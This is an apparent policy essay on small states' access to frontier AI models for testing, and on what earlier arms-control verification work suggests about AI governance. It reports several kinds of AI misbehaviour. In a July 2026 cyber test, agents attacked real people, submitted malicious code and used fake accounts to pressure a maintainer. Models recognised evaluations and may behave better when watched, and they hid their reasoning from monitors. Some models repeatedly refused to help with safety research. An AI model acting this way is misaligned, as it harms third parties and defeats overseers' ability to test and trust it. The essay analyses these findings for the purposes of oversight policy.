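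Better access has allowed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to study questions that small states can't. In December 2025, the UK government announced that the institute's experts had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, but that finding a general method took several hours on a newer model, compared with minutes on an earlier one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. One of the four was an early version that the public could not yet use. The tests found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research.

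Even Britain's AISI can lose its access. Early in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for British review, and some people in Britain feared that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models. The White House had asked both companies not to share them with AISI until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners received them (Reuters, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

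The US government had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI then tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. The interruption was short, but it came when the institute's results would have been most useful. Britain has a close intelligence alliance with the United States and a prime minister who can raise the matter with the president, so a country with less influence in Washington, such as Switzerland, might have waited longer.

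### Why tests are becoming harder to interpret

In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. They increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Testers therefore learn less than before from reading a model's reasoning to find out why it behaved well.

The models also seem to recognise tests more often. An early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. That doesn't prove that it behaved better because of its suspicion, but it makes a good result hard to trust. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the tasks it takes to be real, and in 0.5 percent of those it thinks may be tests. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, testers will see misbehaviour in

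0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 0.7%

of tasks. If ordinary work makes it suspicious only 10 percent of the time, its users will see misbehaviour in about 4.6 percent of tasks, more than six times as often.

Testers could look for this effect by comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't. But only 4 runs in 100 would have no such mention, and testers would need the full written reasoning, which the public product often hides. If models recognize tests but stop mentioning them, testers will need to look inside the model, which requires the weights or a developer willing to run the experiment for them.

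AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, had already examined how oversight might deteriorate, drawing on interviews with 25 experts. The December results suggest that small states are falling further behind. They are still negotiating over early access to models, while the most important questions increasingly require access to the models' reasoning and weights.

### The July 2026 test

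More access also brings more danger for the tester. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with internet access on and the models' safety filters off. Anthropic describes running models without their cyber safeguards as standard for such evaluations, which are meant to measure what a model can do. Some of the agents went beyond the task and targeted real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

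The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, which occurred in ten of 122 attempts at the evaluation. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At the average rate of ten in 122, a small institute that made 20 attempts would have about an 82 percent chance of at least one such incident.

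Experts disagreed about how much blame AISI deserved. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that nobody should run such tests without monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the experiment was good science and approved of AISI's decision to disclose what had happened, but agreed that it should have been monitored from the start.

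AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Both would be a heavy burden for a small institute. The UK test began on a Saturday, so live monitoring would have to cover weekends. Keeping one person watching for all 168 hours of a week takes about five people on 35-hour weeks, nearly half of a team of 12. The institute could instead run dangerous tests only in office hours, or have software stop an agent that contacts an outside address, but either choice would limit what it can test.

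Checking past tests also takes a lot of work. AISI scanned about 40,000 old records, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour. At ten seconds per message, a person would need about 11,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, to read them all. A small institute would have to rely on an automated reader, and Singapore has already seen in the joint exercises that these can be lenient.

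It can also be unclear who should pay if a test causes damage. Suppose an agent run by a Norwegian ministry damages a Canadian company's server. The testers did not intend to hack anyone, which would probably protect them from criminal charges, but the company could still sue for negligence. The ministry might blame the developer or the contractor who built the test environment. The parties would be wise to agree in the contract, before the first run, who pays for damage, who can stop a test and who must warn the victims.

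Such incidents give developers reason to be selective about who tests their models. Anthropic found that four other break-ins by its models all happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A country that wants to test models without safeguards will have to show that it can contain them.

AISI's follow-up work shows why these risks are worth taking. When its researchers replayed the July scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found either result without access to those models and their reasoning.

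### Competence or power

People who want small states to specialise tend to believe that developers will give access to testers who are good enough. Britain's institute has no legal right to any model, yet developers have repeatedly given it early versions. In return, developers get free work from experts and a judgement that customers trust more than the developers' own. At the signing in Singapore, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann admitted that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". On this view, developers would have reason to invite an institute in Reykjavik if it were unusually good at one difficult kind of test.

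The opposing view is that a country's access depends on its power. A developer lets testers in while their findings are useful or harmless to it, and can shut them out when a result threatens a launch or a share sale. A large country can respond with a law, a purchasing ban or a call from its head of government, while a small one can only complain. Being good at testing could even make a small country more likely to lose access, since better testers find more that the developer would rather keep quiet.

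Anthropic and OpenAI have sought a good deal of control over what testers publish because they fear losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026), although both have publicly supported evaluators' editorial independence. Someone who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. One proposal would bar evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. A team of 100 could manage under that rule, but a team of 12 covering three developers would have only four people for each.

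The events of 2026 don't fit either view neatly. The first refusal in September came about five weeks after AISI disclosed the July test, but the timing alone is weak evidence of punishment, and the reported reason for the second refusal was a request from Washington that also covered OpenAI. AISI then got an early model from Anthropic again, even though its findings had embarrassed the company, which is some evidence that competence matters. However, Britain has both a skilled institute and a powerful government, so its experience can't show which mattered.

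Singapore has one of the most experienced institutes outside the large countries, and its state investor is among Anthropic's main backers, but neither has brought it priority access. The EU has also struggled to get access despite its legal power, though the AI Office could not use most of that power until August. Competence probably makes a developer willing to consider a tester, but access then depends on the developer's interests and the US government's wishes. In July the administration began dictating which organisations could use the newest models, according to sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that it approves releases. If that continues, a small institute will have to persuade the US government as well as the developer.

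### What would settle the disagreement

The best evidence of enough access would be a small institute that published an unwelcome result about a named model and still got the developer's next one, as early as before and with the same freedom to examine it. The result would have to harm the developer, for example by delaying a launch or losing it a contract, because developers can easily tolerate minor criticism. If several developers kept giving access after such results, the case for specialising would be much stronger.

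If the institute lost its access, checking which other testers had also lost theirs would help show why. A developer that cut off only the institute that had criticised it, and kept working with testers in other countries, would look as if it were punishing the institute for its findings. If every foreign tester lost access in the same week, a government order or a security scare would be a more likely cause. If a country with weak testers but plenty of data-centre sites got early models before Singapore did, that would suggest that access depended on more than testing ability.

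No small state has yet tested whether developers would retaliate if it published critical findings about a named model. Singapore's published agent tests identify models only by letter, so developers have had little reason to retaliate. The lack of retaliation may also be misleading, because an institute that fears losing access can soften its report and never find out whether the fear was justified.

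Small states could improve the evidence by publishing the terms of each test. They could state when access began, which model version and records the testers saw, whether the developer could edit the report, and whether the institute received the next model. Singapore could propose such terms to Anthropic under their existing memorandum, and the company's answer would also be worth publishing.

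## Do powerful states and companies follow rules that small states propose?

If Singapore proposed terms for testing, Anthropic could follow them, agree to them but not follow them, or never reply. Small states have made proposals to much stronger parties before, and those in arms control are old enough for their results to be known. Ireland drafted a rule on nuclear weapons. Sweden and Norway helped design a monitoring system, Finland and Switzerland built laboratories that rivals could trust, and Norway studied how to inspect a weapon without learning its secrets. Small states now want similar roles in AI.

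### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

In October 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to act against the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them at the time. Most proposals tied this problem to a test ban or to general disarmament, on which the great powers were deadlocked. Aiken wanted to treat it separately, because each of the three nuclear powers had some reason to keep others from getting the bomb.

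Aiken withdrew the draft for lack of support but asked for a vote on one paragraph that recognised the danger. Thirty-seven countries voted for it, none voted against, and 44 abstained, including the United States. Aiken then revised the text every year. In the 1959 version, he asked nuclear powers not to hand over control of their weapons, which let the United States keep bombs in Europe under American guard. The United States voted for that version and the Soviet Union abstained. In 1960 the Soviet Union voted in favour and the United States abstained. In December 1961 the assembly unanimously adopted a version asking nuclear powers not to give anyone else control of the weapons or the information needed to make them, and all other countries not to make or acquire them.

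The first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, contain much the same bargain. The two superpowers agreed to it for their own reasons, not because Ireland persisted. China had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and both superpowers worried about West Germany. Moscow also objected to an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, and the two sides agreed on the treaty's core only after Washington dropped that plan. They would probably have made some treaty without Ireland, but Aiken gave them a formula that had already been publicly debated for four years, so neither had to accept the other's draft.

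The superpowers were less willing to limit themselves. Other countries insisted on an article about disarmament, but the nuclear powers, which still have their weapons, promised only to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline.

### Seismologists and the test ban

A country that wants to ban underground nuclear tests must be able to tell a small explosion from an earthquake thousands of kilometres away. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to study how countries could do this together. Swedes chaired it, and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic observatory, was its scientific secretary. Because the group studied how to detect tests and left the question of a ban to diplomats, it could keep working after the American, British and Soviet talks on a ban broke down in 1980.

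NORSAR's main instrument is an array, a set of seismometers spread over a wide area. American money built it around 1970, because Norway is a good place from which to listen for Soviet explosions. A computer shifts each recording to allow for the time the wave takes to cross the array, then adds the recordings together. With n sensors the signal grows n times, but random noise partly cancels out and grows only √n times. The signal therefore stands out better by a factor of

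n / √n = √n

so 25 sensors give a fivefold improvement.

From 1984, the group ran three large trials in which countries exchanged seismic data. Negotiators began work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994 and adopted much of the group's design. The treaty's monitoring system, which also detects sound waves and airborne radioactive particles, has 321 planned stations and 16 laboratories. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

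The great powers accepted the monitoring system when they were ready to stop testing. The Soviet Union had set off its last explosion in 1990 and the United States in 1992, more because the Cold War had ended than because of seismology. The experts had already designed the system, which helped diplomats finish the treaty in under three years. But the treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

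### Laboratories for the chemical weapons treaty

Finland, a neutral country during the Cold War, began a research project on how to identify chemical weapons in 1973, two decades before there was a treaty to enforce. It published the methods in manuals known as the Blue Books and gave them to the negotiators in Geneva. The project became VERIFIN, an institute at the University of Helsinki. Like Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, it is approved to analyse samples for the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention.

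A laboratory keeps this status by passing regular tests. It gets samples containing undisclosed chemicals and has 15 days to identify them. It fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. When inspectors collect a real sample, they split it between at least two laboratories and add control samples, so that the chemists don't know which is which. If two laboratories each wrongly report a nerve agent once in 100 samples, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same sample once in 10,000.

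The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. They would almost certainly have done this without Finland. Both had good chemists, but neither had a laboratory whose results the other side would believe. Finland and Switzerland offered neutral laboratories, and because of the blind tests, nobody had to take their neutrality on trust.

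Even so, a great power can reject a result it dislikes. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Russia's foreign minister claimed that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found a different substance, which Russia said pointed to the West. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons replied that it had itself put a precursor of that substance in a control sample. That spring, the Dutch authorities caught Russian intelligence officers who planned to travel to Spiez.

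### Norway and the mock warhead

A country that promises to dismantle a warhead can't simply let foreign inspectors watch, because they might learn how to build one. In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors could become confident that a warhead had been dismantled, without seeing anything secret. Norway was a useful partner because it had no nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade Britain to show it a weapon design, so the two countries couldn't avoid the problem by sharing secrets.

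Britain and Norway swapped roles in a 2009 exercise in Norway, with Norwegians acting as the nuclear power and British experts as the inspectors. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt, and the inspectors sealed its containers and followed them through the process. The two countries also designed an information barrier, a detector in a closed box that measures the radiation from a container and shows only a green or a red light. The host fears that the box will reveal too much, and the inspectors fear that it will show green whatever is inside. One remedy is to build several identical boxes, pick one at random for the inspection, and let the inspectors take apart another.

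The United States and Sweden later joined in larger exercises, so the work did interest a great power. The United States and Russia had already studied similar devices with the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1996 and 2002, then dropped them. Norway could improve the method, but it couldn't make nuclear powers want to disarm. No treaty has used the method, because no nuclear power has agreed to dismantle warheads in front of foreign inspectors.

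### How AI differs

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a commitment by the Soviet government bound the factories that made them. Private companies own frontier models, but treaties can cover private companies too. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into private factories, and the American chemical industry supported it. Hardly any chemical companies made money from nerve agents, though, so the treaty put little of their revenue at risk. AI developers have more to lose, because a rule that delays a frontier model delays the product they depend on.

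AI also changes much faster than the technology in the earlier cases. Underground explosions shook the ground in the same way in 1996 as in 1976, so a method developed over those 20 years still worked at the end, whereas an AI benchmark can be useless within two years.

| Small state's first step | Treaty that used it | Years from first step to treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's draft, 1958 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | 12 |
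| Finland's research project, 1973 | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | 24 |
| Sweden's group of experts, 1976 | Test-ban treaty, open for signature 1996 | 20 |
| Norway's work with Britain, 2007 | None | 19 so far |

At Ireland's pace, a rule first proposed in September 2026 would take effect in 2038. The same table is also a reason not to dismiss the September call yet. Less than three months after Aiken's first attempt, Ireland had only a withdrawn draft and a vote in which most countries abstained.

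The lack of an agreed signal is harder to get around. Even seismologists had trouble with theirs. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and each side estimated the other's yields from the magnitude of the shock. With the yield Y in kilotons, one widely used pair of formulas is

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

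A Soviet test in Kazakhstan at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would register about magnitude 6.08. The Nevada formula would give a yield of about 470 kilotons for that magnitude, more than three times the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations, but many seismologists replied that the rock under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic wave than the rock under Kazakhstan. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites to improve the estimates.

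AI testers have no measure as good as seismic magnitude. Singapore and South Korea agreed on the tasks and how to mark them, but still got 58 and 35 percent for the same model. A frontier model may also act more carefully when it detects signs of a test, whereas monitoring doesn't change how a bomb explodes.

Finally, the great powers mostly agreed to rules when they saw little advantage in continuing what the rules restricted. By 1968 neither superpower wanted more nuclear countries, and by 1990 neither had much use for nerve gas. The United States and China both see a large advantage in continuing to develop AI. The Irish case suggests that they might still agree to keep dangerous abilities away from third parties such as terrorists, and that small states may not like the result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement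 under which countries without approved rules for frontier AI couldn't import advanced chips. This would restrain small states such as Singapore at least as much as it would restrain California.

AI should be easier to monitor than nuclear technology because its supply chain has fewer companies. Belfield points out that each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors would have to watch perhaps five to ten companies. The largest training run might also need five gigawatts of power by 2030, which is hard to hide. Belfield concedes that these advantages would help much less if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

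A great power can also reverse its own rules quickly. Belfield's paper starts from an American order that required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after the paper's date.

### Where Basel's rules came from

The history of the 1988 capital rule counts against Andrey's hope that Geneva could do for AI what Basel did for banks. After the debt crisis of 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese competitors, which held less, would undercut them. American regulators therefore sought a rule that would apply to foreign banks too, and in January 1987 they published a joint proposal with the Bank of England.

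London and New York were the two most important financial centres, and foreign banks needed permission to operate there. Other countries saw that their banks might soon have to meet the Anglo-American standard. Japan agreed to it during 1987, the Basel Committee published a proposal that December, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule. Switzerland took part as a member, but the decisive text came from Washington and London. The committee has had Dutch and Swedish chairs but never a Swiss one.

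Large members can also fall behind on what they have agreed. The committee completed its last big package, known as Basel III, in 2017 and set a starting date of January 2023, which the United States missed.

The comparison therefore supports a narrower hope than Andrey's. A committee in Geneva could turn an agreement between two powerful regulators into a world standard, and its staff could have a draft ready when the regulators wanted one. The pressure for such a standard would have to come from companies that already face a costly rule at home and want their foreign rivals to face it too.

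### What the companies asked for

Some of that push may already exist. In June 2026, three months before the September call, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate governments, including to slow frontier development when necessary. Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* that the proposal came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that slowing global AI development would probably be good, if anyone could do it, citing internal evidence that models were beginning to help train their successors.

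Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the message at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. He said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

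These requests may be sincere and still serve the companies' interests. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford the testing and verification they propose. A company that asks for a worldwide slowdown also gives up nothing until governments agree on one. But small states can use these requests to support their own. When Norway asks for pre-release testing, it can quote the developers' own warnings, as Støre did.

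### Washington and Beijing

On 22 September, the day after the Nordic launch, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. There is no sign that he had the September call in mind.

Meanwhile, American officials were negotiating with China. Roytburg reports that in New York that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that by 26 September both governments had confirmed a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according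 to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

Trump also spoke against AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports differ on what kind he opposed. He told the other leaders that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and wouldn't allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters to Norway and Singapore because a president who dislikes strict rules might accept a light international one, such as a shared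 form for incident reports, while a president who dislikes global rules would refuse even that.

Trump met Xi Jinping later the same day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set some minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gave no details. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said Xi called for coordination to prevent AI risks and Trump called for cooperation, but it described no mechanism. The two leaders also reportedly agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

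Xi has talked about human control more consistently than Trump. At the White House on 24 September, he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". China's government had used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. That was well before Norway and Finland launched the September call, which has similar language, on 21 September, and before speakers at the Security Council came even closer to Xi's words on 23 September.

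China also has its own institution to promote, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It began work in July with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, Roytburg notes. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. If the Nordic countries get the international body they want to explore, China may well question the need for a second one.

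### London and Paris

Britain responded most warmly. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails he wants countries to agree on: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

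The institute had warned Burnham that AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them, though it was very unsure of this. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, which leaves them to decide whether to comply.

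The companies had made more specific promises three weeks earlier, in the Paris declaration of 9 November. Developers committed to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to have ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. All the signatories promised to work on common evaluation methods and early warning, and to publish their evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format.

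The wording on outside testers is weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company could keep that promise without admitting any new testers. The signatories also set no shared limit on acceptable risk, as Stanciuc pointed out. Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States didn't sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

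Officials were still changing the document after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries on the first day. The Dutch government's copy from the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the first list. It also adds verification to the areas that need urgent results. Governments that join late can evidently still influence the text, so countries such as Singapore and Switzerland, which appear on neither list, could do so with little effort.

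### Who borrowed from whom

To tell borrowing from coincidence, it helps to check which text came first, whether the later one cites the earlier one, and whether the idea in both could have come from another source.

| Response in 2026 | What it shares with the Nordic or Singaporean texts | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, June | International coordination | None, since they came first |
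| US-China incident channel, September | Reports of AI incidents | None. Bessent proposed it in the week of the Nordic launch, a month before Singapore's pilot |
| Xi at the White House, September | Human control | None. China had used the phrase since 2023 |
| Paris declaration, November | Testing, common standards, incident reports | Names the September call, but no Singaporean text |
| Manchester Compact, November | Human control, incident reports, independent checks | The announcement names neither |

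Only the Paris declaration credits the Nordic countries. It lists the September call among the earlier efforts it builds on, along with the G7's work and the companies' promises at Seoul. Norway and Finland signed the declaration, so they may have asked for the mention.

Singapore may have had some influence without credit. Twelve days after its prime minister proposed the incident-reporting pilot at the October leaders' meeting, the Paris signatories recognised the value of two similar steps, agreeing on a classification and exploring a mechanism for cooperation. Norway and Finland were present both times and could have passed the idea on. But the drafters could also have taken it from the OECD, which had published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025.

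The Nordic text could also reach the G20 through Britain, which signed the Paris declaration. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported straight after the meeting that the British government wanted to take international norms on AI to the G20. However, according to Stanciuc, Burnham had already talked about brokering a global agreement in the week of the Nordic launch, so he didn't need to get the idea from Oslo.

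### Heard, copied or obeyed

Powerful governments and companies hear a small state's proposal when they respond to it or cite it. They copy it when they use its wording or design in their own texts. They obey it when the rule leads them to do something burdensome that they would not otherwise have done.

About 30 countries had signed Norway and Finland's call by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), and the Paris declaration brings the call to the attention of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The countries at the October meeting heard Singapore's proposals, but no frontier developer or superpower is known to have responded to them.

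There is some evidence that the commitments made in Paris copied small states' proposals, but no evidence that they included an idea that could only have come from Norway, Finland or Singapore. Developers' most concrete new promise there was to be able to shut their models down, which isn't among the September call's three demands. Ireland had much clearer influence on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which plainly resembles its 1961 resolution, but the process took ten years.

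Powerful states and companies have not yet followed rules proposed by small states. No developer is known to have delayed a model, admitted a new tester or reported an incident because of a Nordic or Singaporean text. In the clearest case of compliance that autumn, a small state had to follow a powerful state's rule. Days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced American chips going to data centres in Singapore and four other countries, to keep Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. Singapore can object, but its data centres need the chips.

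So far this fits Leicht's prediction that outside pressure on developers will fail, but three months of evidence can't distinguish failure from a slow success like Ireland's. The Paris promises offer an early test. If Anthropic or OpenAI lets in an evaluator it had previously turned away and cites the declaration as the reason, at least one government text will have changed what a developer does. The declaration won't have changed their behavior if both only publish the documents they were already publishing.

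The older cases also suggest that even a successful treaty may win little obedience from powerful states. The United States made a real concession when it gave up its planned NATO nuclear fleet, partly to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it did so to satisfy the Soviet Union, and Ireland could not have demanded it.

### Direct talks and verification

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their treasury and trade officials talk regularly, so the two governments don't need Norway to carry messages or Switzerland to host their meetings.

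Small states were still useful during the Cold War, even though the superpowers negotiated directly with each other throughout. The superpowers took a formula from Ireland and a monitoring design from a group led by Swedes. Neither superpower could easily produce evidence that the other would believe.

The new incident channel may create the same need. Suppose China tells the United States that a Chinese company's agent broke into an American power company by accident. The US government will want to know whether it was an accident or an attack. A laboratory in a third country could rerun the agent with the same tools and instructions and see how often it attempts a break-in. If the model were open-weight, as many Chinese models are, the laboratory could do this without the developer's consent, provided it had the logs. It would need consent to test a closed American model. Without that consent,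 it could investigate only Chinese accidents, so it would soon look partisan and be of little use to either side.

Checking a limit on training would be closer to Norway's work on warheads. Belfield describes one proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody has declared. The auditor finds out whether the chip is in use and learns nothing about the computation, much as the Norwegian box shows only a coloured light. If a developer secretly uses 5 percent of its chips, the chance that 60 random challenges hit at least one of them is

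1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only if the auditor has a complete list of the chips. A developer with an undeclared building elsewhere would pass every time. Both sides would also have to trust the equipment, which they could again check by building several devices and taking one apart.

Other promises would be nearly impossible to check. To verify that people take part in military decisions, an inspector would have to distinguish an officer who thinks about a target from one who approves whatever target the software displays, even though both would leave the same record.

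Washington and Beijing have agreed to exchange views and report incidents, but neither has yet accepted a limit that an outsider could check. If they did, both would also have to accept the country doing the checking. China might object to Norway because it is in NATO, and the new chip rule suggests that Washington doesn't fully trust data centres in Singapore. Switzerland has fewer such problems, though Russia's treatment of the Swiss laboratory at Spiez shows that neutrality doesn't protect a laboratory from a state that dislikes its results.

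Finland also had no treaty to serve in 1973, and no promise that anyone would use its methods. An AI laboratory could start the same way, by rerunning known accidents on open-weight models and publishing how well two teams' results agree. But it would have to work much faster, because the models it practised on would be obsolete long before a treaty was ready.
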